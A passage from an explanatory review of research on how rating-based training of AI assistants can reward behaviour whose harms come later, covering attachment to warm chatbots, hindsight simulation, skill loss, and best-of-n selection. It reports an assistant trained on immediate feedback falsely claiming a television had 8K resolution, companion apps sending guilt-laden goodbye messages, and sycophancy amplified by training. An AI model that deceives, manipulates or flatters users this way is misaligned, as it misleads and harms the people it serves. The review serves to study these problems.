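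There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the three groups already differed before the month began, when 31.6% of the personal group chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would seldom produce such a gap in groups this large. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, but the gap may mean that the people who remained in each group were no longer comparable. Second, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were left in the analysis. Of those excluded, 644 had missed too many daily tasks, so people who got bored with the chatbot were likely to drop out of the results.

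### Where the results disagree

The studies differ on who is at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found small effects across ordinary users, which were no larger among people with weaker social ties or more prior trust in AI advice. Fang and colleagues found no average effect of the assigned condition, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot heavily. In Kirk and colleagues' study, wanting rose while liking fell in a minority of participants, and warmth made that minority somewhat larger.

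Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. The clearest example is in the two papers on the OpenAI trial. The same month of conversations changed where people said they would take a personal problem, but the assigned topic had no detectable effect on loneliness. Stated preferences may change before wellbeing does, or wellbeing may never follow.

A longer study gives some support to the first possibility. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and to use it more for companionship than before. In the second survey, more intensive users tended to spend less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to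 report lower wellbeing. The link from early use through later use to wellbeing was weak, at −0.03 on a standardised scale. The same survey measured later use, time with people and wellbeing, so the results can't show whether using the chatbot reduced time with friends or made up for a lack of it.

Habits can also form around harmless things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming. Without this kind of comparison, researchers might blame the AI for a habit that any pleasant daily task would create.

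### What a fresh simulated user could report

A simulated user meeting the assistant for the first time can, at best, report what a real person would report after a first session. Several of the results above are reports of this kind, but others can be seen only by comparing sessions or by looking at the person's life outside them.

| Result | What a fresh simulated user can report |
|---|---|
| Warm assistants lead by 11 points in the first session | The whole result |
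| Most people choose the flattering AI after trying three | The whole result |
| After one flattering talk, people expect friends to take more effort | The whole result, if its description includes a friend |
| The lead shrinks from 11 points to 4 | The first figure only |
| Sadness at losing the AI grows over a month | A newcomer's sadness only |
| Interest in taking personal problems to a chatbot grows over a month | A newcomer's preference only |
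| Satisfaction with other people is lower after three weeks | Nothing, because it meets nobody between sessions |

The simulator has to react as people do even in the top rows. The simulated twins in *PRISM-X* did not reproduce people's mild liking for relationship-seeking assistants, so a developer who relied on them would have got the first row wrong as well.

The table also shows the limits of giving a simulator memory. A simulated user that got used to warmth as fast as people do would report the smaller lead in the twentieth session, but would still rate the warm assistant higher. To notice dependence, the developer would also have to ask it about wanting and compare that trend with the trend in liking. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking assistants look best.

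Counting how often real users return is an imperfect substitute for measuring wanting, because people also come back when an assistant is useful. Time spent can also rise because of manipulation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. The messages made users stay longer, but that is little evidence that they wanted the conversation more.

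### Paid users on a fixed schedule

The trials measure liking better than wanting. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and had to talk to the AI every weekday, so a change in their urge to use it couldn't show up as more or fewer sessions. Apart from the goodbye task, the evidence on wanting consists of what people said about their feelings and plans. Shi and colleagues likewise note that they didn't observe whom participants turned to with their problems.

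Payment probably also changed who stayed. About 91% of those who started the UK conversations reached the final session, whereas about 25% of the people in the Character.AI follow-up (108 of 439) had stopped using the service within the year. The paid trials therefore include many people who would ordinarily have stopped using the assistant, which may make the average effects smaller than among people who choose to continue. On the other hand, someone who dislikes an assistant in ordinary life can leave before becoming attached to it.

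Three or four weeks is also a short time to study dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues say the effects they found could grow or level off over months or years. The trials recruited from the general population, so their averages are weak evidence about users in a mental-health crisis, who may react very differently.

### When reliance is reasonable

A person who has worn glasses for ten years enjoys them no more than on the first day, and losing them would disrupt her week. She wants them far more than she likes them, but this isn't a problem because they still help her see. Rising attachment with flat or falling enjoyment is therefore only a warning sign, and the next step is to check whether the person still benefits.

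People may also come to rely on an AI because they have learned something true about it. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Afterwards, 70.1% of them chose an AI over a stranger for the next conversation of this kind, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. This shift towards the AI is sensible if people had underestimated it, but less clearly so when the alternative is a close friend, an option the experiments did not include.

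The largest group in the UK trial, at 45.2%, came to both like and want the AI more, as one would expect of people who had found something worthwhile. Participants also found the assistants about as helpful at the end as at the beginning. Continuing to use one for help could be reasonable if users keep the skills to judge that help.

The extra attachment that warmth produced is harder to defend. Warm assistants left people sadder to lose them and keener on AI companionship, but were no more helpful and did not measurably improve anyone's health. A defender could reply that pleasant company is a benefit in itself, even if it lifts the mood only briefly, and that a month of it did no measurable harm. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make that reply less convincing, because flattered users were less satisfied with other people and may not have seen this as a drawback of using the AI.

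## Harm that appears after the rating

A man who bought a vacuum cleaner on an assistant's advice gave the conversation a 9 before he learned that the machine couldn't handle dog hair. A hindsight rating would have come after he had used it. A developer who needs thousands of ratings can't wait a week for each one, so some researchers have a model simulate the outcome before asking for a rating.

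### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, worked out this repair in detail. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They separate the conversation from what the user does afterwards, and define the user's utility as the total value of what follows. In slightly simplified notation,

$$U = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \gamma^{n} u_n$$

where $u_n$ is the value to the user of the $n$th step after the conversation, $N$ is how many steps we look ahead, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

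The user gives an immediate rating before any of this has happened. Let $s$ be the facts that will determine the outcome, such as whether the vacuum can deal with dog hair. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, and $E(s,z)$ the average utility if the facts are $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The *foresight value* is the utility the user expects when rating. The *hindsight value* is the utility of the outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are likely under a model of the world.

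$$V_{\text{fore}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,E(s,z) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \sum_s p(s)\,E(s,z)$$

The two sides differ only in their probabilities. On the left, $b(s \mid z)$ is how likely the user thinks $s$ is after talking to the assistant. On the right, $p(s)$ comes from a *world model*, a model that predicts consequences. Liang and colleagues do not include the conversation in its input.

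Suppose a vacuum that can handle dog hair is worth 1 to the man, one that can't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The real chance that this one can is 30%. If the assistant tells him so, he buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it assures him that the vacuum is excellent for pets, he may put the chance at 90% and buy it. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training on his immediate ratings therefore favours the false assurance over the honest answer, while training on hindsight ratings does the opposite.

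Immediate ratings can be gamed in this way because the user is rating an expectation that the assistant's own words helped form. The assistant can raise $V_{\text{fore}}$ by giving better advice or by making the same advice sound better, and the second is often easier. Liang and colleagues call the result *positive illusion*, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces replies that score well.

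### An online shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The experiment had five steps.

1. The researchers picked one of ten product categories and put together three products, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant saw the whole table, while the customer didn't see the features and sometimes didn't see the prices either.
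2. Llama-3.1-70B, the model that Kirk and colleagues steered in their month-long trial, played the customer. It had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and in some cases also wanted the lowest price. After talking to the assistant, it bought one of the products or none.
3. The same model compared the conversations in two such shops and said which service was more satisfactory. For immediate feedback, it answered without learning how the purchase had turned out. For hindsight feedback, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement.
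4. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and used them to train two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.
5. They then measured satisfaction and true utility on separate examples. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that missed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough therefore scored 0.77.

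The researchers trained some assistants against a preference model and others directly on the comparisons. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. The table gives the final figures for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a preference model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
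| With a preference model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on comparisons | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their one absolute requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. In one example, a customer needed an 8K television at the lowest price. The assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended the cheapest set, at $1,010, and claimed that it had 8K resolution, although the table did not specify its resolution. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended the cheapest set that actually had 8K resolution, at $1,438.

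The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training only on shopping conversations also seems to have harmed performance on an unrelated task when the feedback was immediate. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at recognising made-up answers in a question-answering test fell from 57% to 50% after this training. With hindsight feedback, it was 58%.

Hindsight feedback removed most of the harm, but the resulting utility of 0.18 is only modestly better than the 0 a customer gets by never buying anything. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because some sets of three products may not include a suitable one.

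The fault in the immediate ratings doesn't seem to come from poor imitation of people. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority preferred the same shop as Llama in all ten. The model's purchasing decisions matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten pairs is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 90% of the time would still match it on all ten pairs about a third of the time. But the result fits the earlier point that better imitation can't fix a rating collected before the harm appears.

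### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the version trained on hindsight feedback. Each person received a requirement, asked the model about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

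| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People initially rated the two assistants almost the same. The difference of 0.05 is well within chance for groups of about 100 people, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either version. After the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point.

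People's immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant also correlated with how well they had actually done, but there was no reliable correlation for the other assistant. Immediate ratings therefore seem more informative when the assistant is more honest, and a developer who trains hard on them may make them less informative.

The study is a fair test of whether information about the outcome changes a rating, but a weaker guide to real regret. Participants finished in about five minutes, so they learned the outcome moments after deciding. They were shopping for an assigned requirement and weren't spending their own money. A real buyer might check the specifications elsewhere before spending $1,000, which would reduce the harm, or might keep a bad television because returning it is a nuisance.

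Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have blamed an assistant that wrongly put them off a suitable product. Liang and colleagues report a related failure in one of their own hindsight-trained models. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant said a $950 dishwasher was the only suitable option, although a $770 one also had them. The $950 dishwasher met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain. Ordinary hindsight covers only what happened, and this customer would also have needed to know about the alternatives. The researchers tested *oracle hindsight*, which adds that information, but real buyers rarely have it.

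### Errors in the world model

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in a simulated outcome do less damage than influenced expectations, because the world model isn't given the conversation. If the world model puts the man's chance of a good result at 45% when it is really 30%, the hindsight value of buying is −0.1 when it should be −0.4. The assistant can't make this error larger by praising the machine, but its praise can inflate the man's own estimate.

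They tested this by replacing the large world model with the assistant's own, much smaller one. With a preference model, the trained assistant's utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. The test was easy for a weak world model, though, because it involved plain facts about products, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, rather than outcomes such as whether someone will be happier after changing careers.

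The argument has two gaps. The first appears if the world model's error is large enough to change which decision looks best. Suppose the world model puts the chance at 60%, which gives buying the vacuum a hindsight value of 0.2 and makes it better than not buying. The assistant can't alter the 60%, but it can still influence whether the man buys, so training would again reward a false assurance that leads to the purchase. Keeping the conversation out of the world model prevents the assistant from inflating an error, but the assistant can still steer people towards whatever the world model overrates.

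The other gap concerns advice whose effect depends on the wording. A vacuum cleaner picks up the same amount of dog hair however the assistant describes it, but if the assistant drafts an apology to a friend, the friend's reaction depends on the draft. To predict that reaction, the world model has to see the draft, which may sway its prediction as easily as it swayed the user.

The repair also covers one decision with one outcome. Liang and colleagues prove that looking further ahead brings the ratings closer to the full utility. If the value of any single step can vary by at most $R$, then comparing two assistants over only $N$ steps misstates the difference between them by at most

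$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

An immediate rating corresponds to $N = 0$. If each step is a day and $\gamma = 0.9$, looking 30 days ahead lowers this limit to about $0.4R$, but a harm that comes 30 days later counts for only 4% as much. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a harm 30 days later keeps 74% of its weight, but reaching the same limit requires looking about 550 days ahead. The proof also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. The researchers acknowledge that one simple simulated outcome may not be enough for situations that unfold in several stages.

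### Better practice and worse exams

Using the wrong vacuum soon shows the buyer her mistake, but someone who has failed to learn something may not find out until she has to do it alone. An assistant can postpone that moment for a long time.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI help with mathematics practice among nearly a thousand high school students. One group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, another used GPT Tutor, whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and the rest practised without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions.

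Two assistants using GPT-4 raised students' grades during practice, GPT Base by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had access. GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss. The researchers attribute the loss to students using GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

A judge that went by practice grades would have correctly preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but it would also have wrongly preferred GPT Base to no AI. The trial shows that a good score can hide a loss, but not that training would select the worse assistant, because training usually compares versions of an assistant with one another.

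The students' own opinions might not have revealed the loss either. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, including the high achievers.

Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but a more accurate assistant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In three experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) gave people a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each problem, so it could answer correctly at once.

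In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without the AI assistant and then three more without it. On the last three, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could easily solve that many whether or not they understood fractions. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group, which left the control group with stronger participants.

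The researchers corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% compared with 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer reliable. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 13 points (76% compared with 89%). The effect therefore remained after the correction, but the first experiment probably overestimated it.

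The control group got more practice, and people with AI may have got used to quick answers and made less effort without them. That is a likelier explanation than that they forgot fractions in a quarter of an hour. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

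### Programmers with a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to ordinary work. They asked 52 people with programming experience to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

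The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work. The AI group was about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been chance. All 26 people with AI finished the second task, but four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The groups differed most on the quiz in finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

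This is a failure to gain a skill rather than a loss of one, but it still matters for the test proposed earlier of what people can do without the assistant. Someone who never learned how the library works can't easily check code the assistant writes with it.

Both groups of participants said they had enjoyed the tasks a great deal, so a rating of enjoyment would not have shown the difference in learning. But the AI group also reported learning less. Unlike the students in the mathematics trial, these programmers noticed at least part of what they had missed, so a developer could have detected some of the harm straight away by asking about learning. Asking a better question at the end of the episode may be enough to detect some delayed harms.

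Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The seven participants who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final fraction problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose these approaches themselves, so the more motivated may have both asked better questions and learned more.

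If the assistant itself caused the split, a developer could train it to explain more and solve less. Episode ratings may not favour that change, because a user who wants a finished program this evening will probably rate one higher than an explanation, just as first-week students may mark down a demanding tutor.

### Trials that found no loss

AI help doesn't always reduce what people can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The review also covers a trial with 117 participants in which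 ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned.

These conflicting results make it hard to predict the effect of a particular conversation. A judge would sometimes be wrong if it treated every complete answer as harmful, or if it never considered whether a complete answer could do harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the fraction and programming experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

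The studies agree more on the narrower claim that work done with AI is a poor measure of what a person can do without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance with AI overestimated their later performance alone. Those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items per minute once it was removed, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes the same distinction for competitive programmers. One programmer may use AI in place of practice and another to support it. Both can produce the same code while differing in skill, so a judge that reads only the code can't tell them apart.

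### What hindsight would have to simulate

A developer could try to extend hindsight ratings to learning. After each simulated lesson, a world model would predict how the student would do on an exam taken without AI, and the judge would see that prediction before rating the lesson.

This has the same problem as the drafted apology. What a student learns depends on what the assistant said, so the world model has to read the lesson, and a fluent explanation may lead it to overestimate how much the student has understood. Giving the simulated student the exam may not help much either. A language model playing a beginner can already add fractions, and its weights don't change during the lesson. If it fails the exam, it may only be playing its role well. The developer would need real exam results to learn which lessons leave students able to work alone, much as Google needed long studies to learn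 which ads make people stop looking at ads.

Even an accurate hindsight rating of each episode would miss a cumulative effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman with the emails can spot 95% of the promises she shouldn't make, and that each evening of help lowers that ability by half a percent of its current level. After one evening she spots 94.5%, and no judge would mark the assistant down for so small a drop. The email turned out well, so the hindsight rating is rightly high. After a hundred evenings she spots about 58%.

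Simulating a longer period after each evening would still miss the decline. A simulation that follows her for a hundred days after the first evening's help, with no further help, would show almost no harm, and so would repeating it with a hundred fresh simulated users. To find the decline, the simulation has to put the same person through the evenings in order and store the effect of each one. It also needs a realistic figure in place of the half percent. The trials on fractions and programming can't supply one, because each tested people only once, straight after a single session.

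## Why training against episode ratings can select harmful behaviour

A judge that rates one evening at a time will miss a slow decline in a user's ability to spot bad promises, but training against that judge might not affect the decline, or might reduce it by accident. The claim that training worsens the decline depends on five premises.

1. The score that training raises depends on one episode alone.
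2. The assistant can behave in ways that differ in *later cost*, meaning the total harm from delayed and cumulative effects.
3. Behaviours that score well tend to have a higher later cost.
4. Training searches hard enough to find these behaviours.
5. Nothing else in the training corrects the result.

All of this can happen even if the assistant doesn't plan ahead. Training makes high-scoring habits more common, and the effects of a habit accumulate for a user who encounters it every evening.

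### A pleasing style and a plainer one

Suppose an assistant can write in a pleasing style or a plainer one. In this invented example, the user's first conversation in the pleasing style is worth 8 to them, and each later one is worth 0.2 less than the one before, while a conversation in the plainer style is always worth 7.

| Episode | Value of the pleasing style in this episode | Pleasing style, total so far | Plainer style, total so far |
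|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 45 | 42 |
| 11 | 6.0 | 77 | 77 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 122 | 140 |

The two styles are worth the same in the sixth episode, and their totals are equal after 11 episodes. After 20, the user would have been 18 points better off with the plainer style.

In every round of training, a fresh simulated judge rates the pleasing style 8 and the plainer one 7, so the algorithm keeps making the pleasing style more likely.

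How far the assistant shifts depends on the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the assistant that best balances score against penalty. In the symbols used earlier for InstructGPT, it gives each reply a probability of

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

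A one-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of the pleasing style by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model uses that style in 1% of its replies, training raises the share to 2.7% with a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) and to 60% with a weak one ($\beta = 0.2$).

The fresh judge is right about people who use the assistant ten times or fewer, because they get more from the pleasing style. In this example, training therefore harms only regular users. They would do best with the pleasing style for five episodes and the plainer one after that, for a total of 143 over 20 episodes, but a fresh judge's ratings never reward the assistant for switching.

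### Why blindness alone does no harm

The example assumes that the style with the higher first rating is also the one whose effect wears off. Without such a link, ratings that leave out later harm neither favour nor penalise it, and training doesn't change the average later harm.

A simple form of selection makes this precise. A developer draws $n$ replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n* selection. Suppose scores and later costs are jointly normal, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is $\rho$, the later cost of a reply is

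$$c = \rho s + \text{noise}$$

where $s$ is its score and the noise is unrelated to the score. Picking replies by score can't change the average of the noise, so the expected later cost of the chosen reply is

$$\rho\, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 replies, $m_n$ is about 1.77. A correlation of 0.3 then raises the later cost by about 0.53 standard deviations, and a correlation of zero doesn't raise it at all. With a correlation of −0.3, the developer would reduce a harm that nobody had measured.

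In the units of later cost, the increase is $m_n\,\rho\,\sigma_c$. Here $m_n$ reflects how hard the developer searches, $\rho$ measures how closely later cost follows the score, and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of later cost across the available replies. The increase is zero if any of these factors is zero.

A higher later cost doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off, because the chosen reply is also better today. If the score measures a real benefit with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, in the same units as the cost, the user's overall change is

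$$m_n(\sigma_s - \rho\,\sigma_c)$$

If today's benefits and later harms have a correlation of 0.3, selection does net harm only when the harms vary more than 3.3 times as much as the benefits. That condition is hard to meet for a single reply, but harms that build up over months may meet it. Over 20 episodes, the pleasing style gains 20 points from its better first impression and loses 38 as its appeal wears off.

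Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't need normal distributions. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply shows some unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than this one. Best-of-n selection changes the rate of the behaviour by exactly

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, U^{\,n-1})$$

The covariance is positive if the unwanted behaviour is more common among replies with very high scores. When $n$ is large, $U^{n-1}$ is close to zero for all but the best-scoring replies, so only the highest scores matter. The same applies to training with a drift penalty, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $U^{n-1}$.

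Selecting for high ratings can favour harmful replies even when they score lower on average. Suppose half of a model's replies are harmless and all score 5. Of the harmful replies, 90% score 4 and 10% score 10, for an average of 4.6. Keeping the better of two replies cuts the harmful share from 50% to 30%. Keeping the best of 16 raises it to 56%, and keeping the best of 64 raises it to 96%, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a harmful reply that scores 10. A developer who tried mild selection first would have concluded that the judge was discouraging harm.

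### What a judge can infer from one episode

A standard simulated judge's score depends on one episode because the judge receives nothing else. But a judge can sometimes predict later effects from the text, as OpenAI's grader for replies that encourage emotional dependence is meant to do. If it predicts well, it gives lower scores to replies that cause more harm later, and training against those scores reduces some of that harm.

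Prediction is much harder when no single reply gives the harm away, as with the evening email check.

Real users bring their history with an assistant to each rating, so their ratings satisfy the premise less strictly. Simulated users have no such history, and they may also resist less within the conversation. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that people were less sycophantic than the assistants they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the assistants from their first response onwards.

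### Where later costs differ

Several of the trials described earlier compared assistants whose later harms differed. For example, students who practised with GPT Base later did worse on their own than students who had used GPT Tutor, and people were sadder to lose warm assistants than reserved ones. But for many requests, such as converting a table to another format, there may be no reply that serves the user well today and badly next month.

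Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has this potential if it could give the user a distorted picture of reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or value-laden decisions. The potential was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

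Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with a hundred million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowering, so their definition may exclude a programmer who never learns how a library works. These figures therefore don't show that coding help does little harm later.

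### Do high-scoring replies cost more later?

The argument depends mostly on this premise, and the evidence for it is mixed. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback clearly supports it, since the assistant's false claims pleased simulated customers and led them to buy unsuitable products. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, makes the broader claim that echoing users' beliefs and encouraging risky actions tend to score well in short-horizon evaluations, so models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. It cites reports of delusional spirals in which users took ordinary supportive language as confirmation of what they feared. These reports show what can happen to some users, but not how often high-scoring replies are harmful.

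The quick ratings from real Claude users, mentioned earlier, suggest the same thing. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for every type of disempowerment potential, with consistent patterns across subject areas. But the effect on training depends on whether the more harmful of two replies to the same request scores higher, and the study didn't have the same user's ratings of different replies. The higher approval could instead reflect differences between users, since people who ask for a verdict on their partner may be easier to please than people who ask for working code.

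Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three public collections of people's comparisons between replies to the same prompt. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on replies to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared four replies at a time. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

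The margins below, in percentage points, show how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

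Across all claims, the most common result was a tie, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with people who were right. Agreement is most likely to do harm in the last row, where the three collections conflict. Voters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreeing with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while participants in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8). In HH-RLHF, it was much weaker when the stakes were high (2.9) than when they were low (12.5).

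So the link between score and harm seems to depend on whom the developer asks and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a collection full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. But they only graded agreement and didn't follow anyone over time to see whether it harmed them.

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested a simulated judge, a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations meant to draw disempowering replies from an assistant and kept the 360 that worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies changed the rate of disempowering replies little.

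This is close to the case of zero correlation. On these prompts, the preference model didn't strongly favour disempowering replies, as users' thumbs-up ratings might have suggested it would, but selecting replies with it didn't reduce disempowerment either. The grader sometimes labelled nearly identical replies differently, and this noise could have hidden a weak correlation. The test also stopped at the best of 32, and stronger optimisation can have a different effect.

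A developer could try to avoid the problem by training on immediate signals that correlate with good long-term results, but the correlation may not hold after training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users attach to replies. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with measures such as whether users kept coming back. That makes it better than a signal with no known connection to later behaviour, but dependent users also keep coming back. A correlation found before training also applies only to the old assistant's replies. Training then favours any reply that earns hearts, including those that earn them for reasons unrelated to long-term benefit.

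### When today's task crowds out tomorrow's benefit

Harm can also arise when the judge does not favour harmful replies, if what it rewards competes with what it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine that maximises a fixed objective counting only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another.

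Suppose an assistant and a student have ten minutes to divide between finishing today's exercise ($x$ minutes) and practising for the exam ($y$ minutes). The lesson's real value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra minute on either activity adds less than the one before. The judge sees only the exercise.

| Minutes on the exercise | Minutes of practice | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
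| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the assistant spends one minute on the exercise when training begins, training first improves the lesson and then makes it worse than it was at the start. The practice disappears because it takes up minutes that could raise the score, even though the judge never rewards skipping practice itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, pushing such an objective to its limit eventually drives the person's real utility below any level one cares to name. The conditions are:

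- Increasing any attribute uses up some of the shared resource.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given standard. (Formally, the set of possible states that meet the standard is compact.) Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough for this, with some technical assumptions.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the lesson, practice can't go below zero minutes, so the loss is limited.

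Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the recommender optimises the first two, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair.

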